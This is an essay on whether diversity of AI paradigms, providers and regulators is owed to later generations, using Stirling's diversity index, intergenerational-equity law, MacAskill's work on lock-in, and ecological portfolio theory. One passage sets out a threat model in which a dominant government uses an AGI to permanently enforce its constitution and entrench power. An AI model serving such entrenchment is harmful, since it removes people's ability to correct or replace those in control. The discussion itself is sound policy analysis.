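# Diversity of AI paradigms, providers and institutions as an inheritance for later generations

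## What diversity means for AI paradigms, providers and institutions

Diversity in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people build AI in several ways, buy it from several suppliers and govern it through several bodies. Some people in AI policy debates argue that those now alive should pass on a range of working options to later generations, even when a single option looks best today. Their argument depends on what later generations would lose if they inherited one good AI system, one supplier and one rule-maker instead of several.

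*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes what might be lost if AI research narrows. Society would have nothing to switch to if a dominant design turned out to have a hidden defect, and the paper gives the combustion engine as a precedent. Some users would lack suitable methods, because one that works for advertising, where data is plentiful, may work badly in schools or hospitals. Inventors would also have fewer ideas to combine. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, joined new learning methods to much older search techniques. Andy Stirling argues in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, a University of Sussex working paper, that people often do not know what could go wrong, let alone how likely it is, and that keeping a spread of options may then be more reliable than calculating probabilities. This argument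 seems to grow stronger the further ahead one looks.

### Three levels

A paradigm is a general way of building AI, with its own architecture (the internal layout of the system), training method, hardware and skills. Klinger and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1950s used symbolic methods to make computers follow logical rules. In the 1980s, researchers built expert systems, which stored the knowledge and rules of thumb of human specialists. Deep learning, in which layers of simple artificial neurons learn patterns from large datasets, advanced rapidly in the 2010s.

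A provider is an organisation that trains AI models or supplies access to them, such as Google. An institution is a body that sets rules or standards for AI or assembles the evidence behind them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites several institutions' work, including a July 2026 report from a United Nations scientific panel, research priorities from a Singapore government agency, and a definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, a standards group. None of these texts is a law, and national regulators add to the number of institutions.

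Diversity at one level is poor evidence of diversity at another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites technical documents for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus. These come from four providers on three continents, but all are language models that came out of deep learning, so they represent one paradigm. A single provider can also work in partly different paradigms, as Google has with its language models and with AlphaGo, a hybrid of deep learning and search built by its DeepMind laboratory. The number of institutions can vary independently of the number of providers, since one international authority could license a hundred providers and a dozen national regulators could supervise the same company.

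Electricity planners encountered diversity at several levels earlier. *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan* (Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki, 2009) lists kinds of diversity that include fuels and generating technologies, supply companies, equipment vendors and monopoly utilities. Diversity at one level doesn't guarantee it at another, since a country's ten utilities may all buy their turbines from the same vendor.

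### Models, monocultures and lock-in

Most current AI products start from a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular job). Customers of a closed model use it through the provider's servers and lose access when the provider withdraws it. This difference matters a great deal for what later generations can inherit, although having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to use them.

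A monoculture is a state in which many users or institutions depend on the same or nearly the same system. The word comes from farming, where a field of one crop can fail all at once, so it suggests something bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming from the analogy alone that monoculture is bad. In their smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both firms use one shared ranking, a given candidate gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. When every ranking is equally likely, the candidate's chance of getting no job is one in three either way, because the number of jobs is the same.

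They do find that monoculture has a drawback, because several different algorithms pool more information than one of equal quality and take more chances on unfamiliar candidates. But a single program that combined those algorithms could do at least as well, if anyone can make one work in practice. So one system may contain a good deal of diversity. It is less clear how far this reassurance extends beyond hiring, where the fixed number of jobs limits how many people a bad ranking can exclude. There is no similar limit on how many banks or hospitals one faulty model could disrupt.

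Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, and it is weaker than diversity. Running copies of a model in two data centres protects users against a power cut at one of them, but not against a mistake that both copies contain. Protecting against a shared mistake also requires components that react differently to the same shock, which ecologists call response diversity.

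Lock-in is a state in which switching to an alternative has become very difficult or impossible. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear reactors, where early military demand locked the industry into a light-water design that was less suitable for civilian use. Lock-in and monoculture can each exist without the other. If everybody uses one model but could move to another within a week, there is a monoculture without lock-in, and later generations have lost little. Ten hospitals that use ten different systems are still locked in if none of them can afford to replace its system.

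### Variety, balance and disparity

Diversity depends on more than the number of options. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that fields from ecology to finance describe it using the same three properties: variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the whole is divided among them) and disparity (how different the types are from one another). Increasing any one of these while holding the others constant increases diversity.

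His central claim is that variety, balance and disparity are each necessary for diversity, but none is enough alone. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, so variety and balance are not enough without disparity. Disparity also needs balance. An energy supply that gets 90 per cent of its output from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three sources that are more alike. A further difficulty is that someone has to define the categories before types can be counted. "Renewable energy" is one type or half a dozen, depending on whether wind, solar and tidal power are listed separately, and "large language model" can likewise be treated as one type or several.

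AI researchers have begun to apply the scheme to datasets. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tests measures of diversity on artificial datasets in which one property changes while the other two stay fixed. For example, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50 while all categories remain equal in size.

Stirling also proposed an index that combines the three:

D = sum over all pairs of (d_ij × p_i × p_j)

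Here p_i and p_j are the shares of types i and j, as fractions of the whole, and d_ij is the distance between them, which one can scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Because each pair counts once, D is half the average distance between the systems of two users drawn at random. The statistician C. R. Rao had derived the basic measure in 1982, which Stirling learned after a journal had accepted his paper. It is now usually called Rao–Stirling diversity.

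Suppose five nearly identical models each hold a fifth of the market, with a distance of 0.1 between any two. Each of the ten pairs contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, for a score of 0.04. Suppose instead that two very different models, at a distance of 0.9, hold half each. The single pair contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, more than five times as much. Adding more near-copies to the first market would raise its score only slightly, because with equal shares and a distance of 0.1, the score stays below 0.05 however many models there are.

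| Invented market | Distance between types | Score if every distance were 1 | Stirling's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, 20% each | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Two models, 50% each | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Three models, 90%, 5% and 5% | 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Three models, a third each | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Ten models, 10% each | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.023 |

The third column matters because it is close to what competition authorities calculate. With every distance set to 1, the index equals (1 − HHI)/2, where HHI is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares that American regulators use to judge concentration. The five near-copies score higher than the two real alternatives on that measure, and Stirling's index reverses the order. Disparity does not always make this much difference. *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* applied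 the index to patents for one type of solar cell from 1975 to 2012 and found that variety alone explained the index's rises and falls.

The index depends on how the distances are measured. Stirling rates each option on a set of attributes, weights the attributes by importance, and treats the ratings as coordinates, so that d_ij is the distance between options i and j. People will choose different attributes. An engineer who fears a shared technical fault would compare architectures and training data, and might put an American and a Chinese language model close together, while a minister who fears a foreign embargo would put them far apart. Stirling therefore offers the index as a way to explore what follows from each set of judgements, and does not claim that any one number is correct. Yoshizawa and colleagues used it this way, interviewing nine energy specialists in Britain and Japan and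 mapping the different electricity mixes that each specialist's judgements favoured.

### Hard cases

Suppose ten companies each fine-tune the same open-weight model and sell it under different names, each with a tenth of the market. There are ten providers, so a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt can switch to another. But the models add little diversity. If the distance between any two is 0.05, the index is about 0.02. If the versions differed only in name, the distance would be zero and they would add no diversity, because Stirling required that splitting one type into identical types leave the score unchanged. A flaw in the base model could affect all ten products. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar "component sharing hypothesis", that wide adoption of one foundation model, or of models with the same training data, makes it more likely that the same people are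 rejected everywhere.

That hypothesis also covers two companies that design their models separately but train them on the same data. This case is harder because the models are only partly different. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) raises the possibility that the dominant models already learn from largely overlapping internet text. In one of its experiments, a pair of language models from two different families consistently outperformed a pair from the same family. This suggests that differences in design matter somewhat, but the models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

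We can't tell how different two models are from how often they give the same answer alone, because two good models will agree on easy questions even if they share no flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how one assumes independent models would have answered, and on which models and questions one compares.

The index has a defect that appears once there are three companies. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) describes three hypothetical industries of equal size, each employing three occupations. In the first version, all three industries share one occupation. In the second, each pair shares a different one. The distance between any two industries is 4/5 in both versions, so the index gives 4/15 for both. But if the industries were AI companies and the occupations were training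 datasets, a fault in one dataset could reach all three companies in the first version and at most two in the second. Van Dam's own measure separates the two versions, but it ranks the first as more diverse (2.08 against 1.89) because it contains more distinct occupations overall, which is the wrong order for someone worried about simultaneous failure. A score of this kind needs a list of shared components beside it.

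The last case is an archived model that nobody can run. Its share of use is zero, so every pair it belongs to contributes zero to the index. This may undervalue the model, since an heir cares less about what people use today than about what could come back into use. Stirling notes that biologists may value stored genetic material whatever its abundance, and a more general form of his index puts adjustable exponents on the distances and the shares. Setting the exponent on the shares to zero makes a rare option count as much as a common one. An estimate of which failures could strike this year should include the shares, but an inventory of what later generations will receive should probably give them less weight. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, would measure the three properties separately, because he thinks the index never resolved how to combine variety with balance.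 Stirling also points out that disparity alone does not distinguish a viable population from a doomed one. If no one has the hardware, software or skills to start the archived model again, later generations will inherit only a record of an option that once existed.

### The price of diversity, and the uses of the word

Stirling writes that diversity is rarely a "free lunch". Deliberately spreading effort means giving some of it to options that look worse. It also raises transaction costs, blurs accountability, weakens standardisation and loses economies of scale. He expresses the value of a whole system as the performance of its parts plus a diversity term, scaled by a coefficient δ (delta) that reflects how much one cares about diversity.

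An invented example shows the effect of δ. One AI model scores 1.0 for performance, its rival scores 0.8, and the distance between them is 0.9. If the rival gets a share p, and we ignore any interaction between the two, total value is 1 − 0.2p + δ × 0.9 × p(1 − p). The best share for the rival is zero when δ is below about 0.22. When δ is 0.5, the best share is about 28 per cent, and average performance drops to about 0.94. However large δ becomes, the rival's best share never exceeds half. Much of the disagreement over whether to keep a lagging AI paradigm alive is about the value of δ, which the formula does not determine.

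Stirling also warns that advocates speak of diversity, a property of a whole system, as a quality of one option, which they may favour for quite different reasons. On this point he cites the memoirs of Nigel Lawson, who became Britain's energy secretary in 1981. Lawson told Parliament that diversification was one of the important arguments for generating more electricity from nuclear power (Hansard, 1983). The government had other motives at the time. Helm's *Energy Policy Since 1979* describes ministers who were promoting nuclear energy and for whom security of supply meant being able to outlast a miners' strike. Four years later, when a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to safeguard the nuclear industry, the minister's whole reply was about protecting diversity (Hansard, 1987). By 1995 the government had decided that diversity did not justify spending public money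 on new nuclear stations (Hansard, 1995).

Lawson was right that nuclear power would add diversity, because coal supplied about 82 per cent of British electricity in 1983 and almost any shift away from it would have made the system more diverse. But this was a weak case for nuclear power in particular, since it supported gas or wind equally well. As late as 2010, Stirling found in *Multicriteria diversity analysis* that energy policy was open to "ambiguity, neglect and special pleading" about diversity.

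Any company or government can present its own AI model as a contribution to diversity. Assessing that claim requires comparing the model with whatever else the money could buy. Another language model with the usual architecture and training data would add a provider but perhaps very little other diversity.

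## The argument that diversity is owed to later generations

An AI market could score well on every measure of diversity without anyone owing that diversity to later generations. The case for such a debt needs four premises:

1. Each generation owes its successors a range of options comparable to its own.
2. Ways of building, supplying and governing AI belong to that inheritance.
3. Concentration narrows those options in ways that are costly to reverse.
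4. Keeping the options costs less than it is worth to the heirs.

The idea of a debt to later generations comes from environmental law, and most of the worry about irreversible concentration comes from philosophers concerned with the far future. The lawyers had forests and aquifers in mind, so their principles need some adapting to apply to AI.

### A trust between generations

Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer at Georgetown University, proposed in 1984 that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations. The trustee of a family fund may not spend the money freely, because it belongs to the beneficiaries. In Weiss's planetary trust, each generation is both trustee and beneficiary, so it may use what it inherits but must look after it for later generations.

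Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, sets out three duties. Conservation of options means keeping natural and cultural resources diverse. Conservation of quality means leaving the planet in no worse condition overall. Conservation of access means giving people today fair use of the inheritance and preserving that access for later generations.

Weiss derives these duties from a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, about a generation that does not know when in history it will live. That generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does, and to be able to use it. Options need their own principle because nobody can predict what later people will value. Weiss gives the example of farmers who adopted crops that were more productive but more vulnerable to changes in climate,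 while wild varieties that could have helped later farmers adapt were disappearing.

In *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations*, Barresi (1997) objected that Weiss's theory does not fit Western legal traditions, although it needs the support of the Western democracies, which had done most of the damage and had the money to repair it. He wanted to base the duty on individual rights among people now alive. Weiss answered in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* that the theory also has to make sense in African and Asian traditions. She preferred to give rights to future generations as a class, but accepted that one could speak of obligations towards them without speaking of rights. Obligations are enough for the argument here, since its first premise is about what people owe and does not require the heirs to hold rights.

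Governments have been more willing to accept obligations to future generations than to recognize their rights. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected five million signatures for a bill of rights for future generations. His campaign did much to bring about a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, but as Weiss points out, the declaration covers the responsibilities of present generations, not the rights of future ones. By 2021 the constitutions of at least 81 states reportedly had some provision about future generations.

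A duty to conserve options is harder to find. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), world leaders promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of people not yet born. They pledged to "honour, promote and preserve cultural diversity and cultural heritage", along with languages and knowledge systems. On technology, they pledged to "harness the benefits of existing, new and emerging technologies", reduce the risks through governance at all levels, and narrow the digital divides between countries. None of these is a pledge to preserve a diversity of technologies, so a world that relied on one AI system, governed it well and gave everyone fair access to it would probably satisfy the declaration.

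### Whether people owe anything in particular

The economist Robert Solow thought that later generations have no claim to most particular things. In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992), he argued that each generation should pass on "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". He made an exception for unique assets such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial. People want most other resources for their usefulness, so a generation may use up its oil if it leaves enough machinery, knowledge and skill to make up for the loss. Under the Hartwick rule, which is a version of this idea, consumption need never fall if society invests the net income from its non-renewable resources in other kinds of capital. A country that earns £10 billion from oil, after extraction costs, would have to invest £10 billion in things like factories.

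This is a serious objection to conserving AI diversity, because people want AI almost entirely for what it does. If one system did everything five others did, and did it better, later generations would be richer by Solow's accounting.

Solow's conclusion depends on the assumption that labour, machinery and renewable resources can always replace a dwindling resource on reasonable terms. If they cannot, he says, an economy might be like a watch that its owner can wind only once. Economists who support "strong sustainability" reject the assumption for at least some natural assets, since extra fishing boats are no use when there are no fish. Others would have society keep critical natural assets above a minimum level and allow substitution beyond that.

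Weiss's point about unpredictable values suggests a different reply that seems more relevant to AI. An accountant needs prices to decide whether a substitute is good enough, and Solow admits that his assumptions about them are "an embarrassing load to carry around". Today's prices mostly reflect what people now alive want. Suppose these people replace a slow AI system whose reasoning anyone can check with a fast one that nobody can check. The new system is better at their own prices, but heirs who care more about checking would consider it worse.

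Weiss and Solow disagree less than they first appear to. Weiss (1993), in *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources*, accepts that a generation can conserve options by inventing substitutes, and Solow wants every generation to have the option of being as well off as its predecessors. The first premise is therefore still defensible if it does not require a generation to keep any particular item. On this reading, a generation owes its successors enough different means to live well by values it cannot predict.

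### Whether AI belongs to the inheritance

Species and monuments clearly belong in a trust, since nobody can remake an extinct species and a replica of the Lincoln Memorial would not be the original. The case for including software is less obvious, because a perfect copy of a model's weights is as good as the original and engineers who understand a design can build it again.

Crop varieties are a closer comparison. Farmers bred many of them, people value them for their uses, and they disappear if nobody sows or stores them. Weiss proposed collecting germplasm (seeds and other living material from which plants can be grown) for neglected crops. She also wanted to conserve traditional peoples' knowledge of useful plants and of practices suited to harsh climates. Such practices are technologies, so her theory can hardly exclude technologies in general. Solow also counts technological knowledge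 and the supply of skills as part of what people inherit.

Weiss has not included AI among the things the trust passes on to later generations. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Weiss (2024) lists it with nuclear weapons and biotechnology as a threat that the trust should now cover, and suggests in passing that it could help people draw lessons from past policies. The second premise is therefore an extension of her theory. It could still be true, since something dangerous, such as a river that floods, can be worth inheriting.

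Read strictly, neither Weiss's theory nor Solow's rule gives later generations a claim to several AI paradigms, because the baseline in both is what earlier generations had or passed on. Weiss says that each generation is entitled to diversity comparable to what earlier generations enjoyed, and for most of history people had no AI. A generation that invents five kinds of AI and abandons four still passes on more kinds than it received. Solow's rule requires people to replace what they take from their inheritance, and a generation that abandons its own invention takes nothing from that inheritance.

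There are two ways around this. One is to use the present generation's range of options as the baseline, as the first premise does, but then someone has to explain why inventors owe their successors every kind of thing they invent. The other, which seems better, is to look at what AI replaces. Schools, courts and hospitals now have many ways of teaching, judging and diagnosing, most of which are older than AI. If they all came to depend on one AI system, and the skills and separate institutions behind the older methods were lost, the next generation would have fewer ways to do this work than people had in 2020. Those older methods were part of the inheritance, so the duty to conserve options applies to them directly.

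The strength of the case for including AI in the trust also differs between paradigms, institutions and providers. A paradigm consists largely of knowledge and skills, which both Weiss and Solow count as part of the inheritance. Institutions have some claim too. In the 2024 declaration, for instance, governments promised to strengthen the distinct political and legal institutions of Indigenous Peoples. Providers have the weakest claim, because it is hard to see why anyone would owe their grandchildren the survival of a particular company. People may owe later generations protection from a supplier that can cut them off, but this comes under Weiss's principle of access more than her principle of options.

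### Whether later generations could reverse the loss

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known recent case for keeping the future open in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Stein's summary in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, he argues that nobody should impose today's values on later people, because they will probably have more insight than people do now, just as people now differ in judgement from their ancestors. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. In a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he hopes that the values guiding the future will be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

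A world that is still exploring moral questions needs some variety because the values that spread most easily may not be the best ones. The economist Robin Hanson quotes MacAskill on this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias. A society can gain influence through a higher birth rate or faster economic growth without being morally better than its rivals. If the whole world shared one set of values, those values would also face much less pressure to change. MacAskill therefore favours free speech, political experiments and more cultural and political diversity.

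This supports diversity of values and of political power, and diversity of AI systems only so far as AI affects those. Even among institutions, more variety does not always mean more exploration. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* credits recent moral progress to liberal institutions such as free speech and religious tolerance. If that is right, adding a few dictatorships to a world of democracies would make it more diverse but probably less exploratory.

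MacAskill has since explained why a loss of openness might last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he adopts a definition of lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. This definition covers more than being unable to switch, since he thinks that in some of the most important cases the people in power could change course but never will.

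One of his examples involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can. A dominant government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of its weights in several places, and regularly use the original version to check that later versions still had the same goal. This redundancy without diversity makes the problem worse, because the copies protect the constitution from change as well as from accidents.

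A regime could start with temporary control and extend it until it was permanent. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40. Five such periods would last 310 years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks somebody could probably achieve it already. More broadly, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That number is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen.

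Some of MacAskill's remedies do involve diversity. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) includes a proposal that armed forces should get their AI from several providers, to make a coup harder. Others keep options open through expiry dates, which let successors choose again without anyone having to run a second system in the meantime. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless legislators renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He also describes Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

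Someone could accept all of this about governments and still doubt that it applies to machines. Later generations will probably have much better AI than people have now. If they wanted a paradigm that their ancestors had abandoned, they could ask their AI to rebuild it from the published research, perhaps in an afternoon, and any effort to preserve it would have been wasted. They might even do better without their ancestors' help. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the related point that space treaties could turn out to be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write better ones.

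This objection seems largely right about designs. Papers and code are easy to store, and a capable AI could probably rediscover much of what they left out. A generation that inherited one capable, trustworthy and obedient system would lose little if nobody had kept the other paradigms running.

But later generations would also have to want an alternative, and MacAskill's point about people in power applies here. A government that owes its position to one AI system has little reason to commission a competing one, and people who grew up with that system may judge every alternative by its standards. If later generations did want an alternative, it would most likely be because the surviving system had a serious flaw. They would then be relying on the flawed system to build its replacement, and they might not notice if it copied the flaw. They may also be short of time, since a hospital whose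 only diagnostic system has failed needs another one that day.

Institutions are the hardest to rebuild. An AI could quickly draft the rules of an independent regulator, but the regulator's independence depends on powerful people accepting its authority. If one government or company has removed every rival, better AI does not give anyone else the power to bring them back, and may make it easier to keep them out.

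Hanson worries instead that the attempt to prevent lock-in could cause it. He doubts that immortality alone would keep an AI's values stable, since cities and firms can outlive their founders by centuries and their values often change a great deal. He is more concerned about a central body strong enough to limit competition between nations while humanity reflects on its values, because such a body might freeze those values itself. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty in what he calls the lock-in paradox, which is that people may need to lock in some institutions to avoid a more complete lock-in of values. AI policy faces the same difficulty, because an authority with the power to keep ten AI companies in business would also have the power to choose which companies survived.

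So the third premise is strong for political power and independent institutions. It holds for paradigms mainly where later generations could not trust their surviving system or would need a replacement quickly. It mostly fails for designs that anyone could recover from an archive.

### Whether the heirs would want what it costs

Weiss did not want her principles to make any generation "sacrifice unreasonably to meet indeterminate future needs". She also thought people who lack basic necessities could not be expected to meet obligations to the future. This matters for AI because, if a weaker system is kept in use for the sake of diversity, some of its users may be patients or schoolchildren who would have done better with the best system.

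How much the benefit to later generations counts depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. A benefit of £100 a century from now is worth about £37 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but only about £5 at 3 per cent. Solow used discounting but called it a concession to human weakness, and thought that no generation deserves to be favoured. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) retells MacAskill's example of a broken bottle on a hiking trail. If a child cuts herself on it, it hardly matters whether this happens next week or in ten years.

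Without discounting, distant benefits and dangers both count in full. An AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon can harm even people who choose not to use it, whereas an extra option is normally harmless because people who dislike it can ignore it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the heirs will need such a model, and that it would then be worth 10 units to them, which makes it worth 2 on average. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster that does 30 units of harm. Over a century, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, which makes the average loss about 2.9. Because this is more than the average benefit, the heirs would be better off if their ancestors had deleted the model.

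These numbers are invented, and the danger added by each additional AI developer is disputed. But the example shows that a risk too small to worry about in any single year can outweigh the benefit of an option over long periods. Weiss's principles also conflict here. Leaving the model available might breach the duty to pass on a planet in no worse condition, while locking it in a guarded archive would deny most of the heirs access. The fourth premise therefore has to exclude options that the heirs could not safely decline.

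The argument must also address heirs who would prefer one excellent system to five poor ones. Weiss compares her trust to an investment fund, which is weaker if its holdings lack either quality or variety. Suppose the excellent system is worth 1.0 when it works and nothing when it fails, while the five poor ones are worth 0.6 together and never all fail at once. The five would be the better inheritance only if the excellent system had more than a 40 per cent chance of failing, and few people would call a system that unreliable excellent.

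A better plan would usually be to use the excellent system and keep one of the poor ones in reserve. If the main system has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the reserve can take over and deliver 0.6, the reserve adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the average value. It would then be worth spending up to 3 per cent of the main system's value on the reserve, or somewhat more if people especially want to avoid total failure. This supports keeping a modest reserve, but not dividing the market equally.

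The heirs might want an alternative even if the excellent system never fails, because they may have purposes its builders never considered. If they can redirect it to those purposes, they lose little by having only one system. But if the builders fixed its aims permanently, it may be excellent only by the standards of people who are no longer alive.

With these changes, the four premises support a narrower conclusion. People alive today should avoid concentrations of power over AI that later generations could not undo, and should keep alternatives that are safe, fairly cheap to maintain and slow to recreate. This duty is strongest for independent institutions and for the human skills that AI might replace. It also covers some paradigms, but it covers providers only to the extent that having several of them keeps power divided or lets customers switch.

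## Ecological insurance and the portfolio effect

A reserve is worth maintaining only if it still works when the main system fails. Much of the confidence that it will comes from ecology, where researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether communities with more species are more stable. They have two main explanations of why diversity might help. Statistical averaging makes a total steadier because its parts do not all vary together. Under the insurance hypothesis, species respond differently to the same conditions, so some do well when others do badly. Either can make the total less variable, which is called a portfolio effect because investors spread their money across several assets for the same reason.

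### Averaging

Most early evidence that diversity brings stability came from studies of totals, such as the yearly weight of all the plants in a field. Doak, Bigger and colleagues pointed out in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* (1998) that such a total almost always becomes steadier as the number of species grows, even if the species don't affect one another. Similarly, a single die often shows a one or a six, but the average of ten dice is rarely far from 3.5. They proposed using this averaging effect as a baseline, to which ecologists could add the effects of species on one another.

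How much averaging helps depends on correlation. Suppose that n species have equal shares of a community, that the output of each has variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean), and that the correlation between any two is ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

Variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

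One species alone has variance σ². Dividing σ² by the result gives the number of unrelated species that would be equally steady:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Actual number of species | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If species' fluctuations have a positive correlation ρ, the effective number of independent species cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many species there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred species are no steadier than two that fluctuate independently.

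Unequal shares also weaken the effect. If H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares, the variance becomes σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]. If ten species fluctuate independently, and one makes up 91 per cent of the total and the other nine 1 per cent each, the total is about as steady as it would be with 1.2 equal species.

### Insurance

Yachi and Loreau developed the insurance hypothesis in 1999 with a mathematical model in which each species responds in its own way to a changing environment. In the model, having more species made the community's output less variable (a buffering effect) and raised its average (a performance-enhancing effect).

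Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally common. Either grass alone averages 7 tonnes. A field kept evenly split between them yields 7 tonnes every year, so the mixture buffers the yield without raising the average. If the grass that suits the weather can spread over the whole field each year, the average rises too, because the field yields 10 tonnes every year. If the two grasses' yields were unrelated, an evenly split field would still average 7 tonnes, but its yield would vary from year to year, with half the variance of either grass alone.

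*Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* attributes buffering to species responding at different times, and the higher average performance to the best performers becoming dominant. A portfolio with fixed shares gets only the buffering, because its shares can't shift toward the best performers.

Both effects need response diversity (different reactions to the same shock), which *Combining field experiments and predictive models* treats as a requirement for any insurance effect. Two grasses are enough in the example because they respond to rainfall in opposite ways. Adding twenty more that grow best in wet weather would not help in a drought. In Yachi and Loreau's model, extra species become redundant at a lower number of species when the species' responses vary more.

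A single versatile species can provide some of the same insurance as a diverse community. Matias, Combe and colleagues (2013), in *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity*, grew bacteria in water that switched between 3 and 80 grams of salt per litre. Generalist strains, which grew about equally well at both concentrations, were more productive and steadier than specialists when grown alone or in pairs. The difference disappeared in mixtures of four strains. The generalists had little or no disadvantage from their versatility, possibly because of how the researchers had isolated them, so the result may not hold widely. But it counts against inferring from ecology that several narrow systems are safer than one broad one.

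Thibaut and Connolly (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, brought these ideas together. They measure variability by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV of the community = √φ × average CV of its species

The average gives more weight to abundant species. Synchrony, φ (phi), is the variance of the total divided by the variance it would have if all species rose and fell in perfect step. When all species have the same variance, φ is one divided by the effective number. Ten such species with a CV of 50 per cent and a correlation of 0.1 have a φ of 0.19, so the community's CV is about 22 per cent.

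The formula shows that a community becomes more stable if its species fluctuate less in unison, but loses some or all of that benefit if each species also becomes more variable. Thibaut and Connolly cite a study of boreal forest patches in which the species fluctuated largely together. In the more diverse patches, individual species were more variable and the community was less stable.

### Evidence from salmon, grassland and the seabed

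Several hundred populations of sockeye salmon breed in the rivers and lakes around Bristol Bay, Alaska. In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (2010), Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues used more than 50 years of records to estimate that the number of fish returning each year is 2.2 times less variable than it would be if they all belonged to one uniform population. According to Scientific American, the fishery has to close about once every 25 years, but would have to close every two or three years without this diversity.

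This comparison is a calculation, because there is no second Bristol Bay with uniform fish to measure. If variability here means the standard deviation relative to the mean, about five equal and uncorrelated populations would give the same 2.2-fold reduction (2.2² is 4.8). Bristol Bay has hundreds of populations, but correlation between them limits their stabilizing effect to that of about five, which is still enough to keep the fishery open in most years.

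Timing is one source of the salmon's response diversity. InvestigateWest reported that young Bristol Bay sockeye enter the ocean over a period of months, so a few bad weeks at sea harm only some of them. Chinook salmon in California's Sacramento River, which have lost genetic diversity to hatcheries and dams, all enter the ocean within weeks of one another.

Even varied populations can share a weak point. In KTOO's *Why sockeye flourish and chinook fail in Alaska's changing climate* (2023), the fisheries biologist Erik Shoen describes this problem among chinook in the Yukon. Conditions vary widely along the river's nearly 2,000 miles, but every fish that spawns there must first swim through the lower river. When conditions in that stretch are bad, the variety upstream doesn't help. The Ecological Society of America's *Managing ecosystems under climate change using nature's hidden design*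 (2026) describes a study's argument that portfolio effects at several levels, from habitats to species, reinforce one another, but the Yukon example suggests that one bottleneck can undo much of that benefit.

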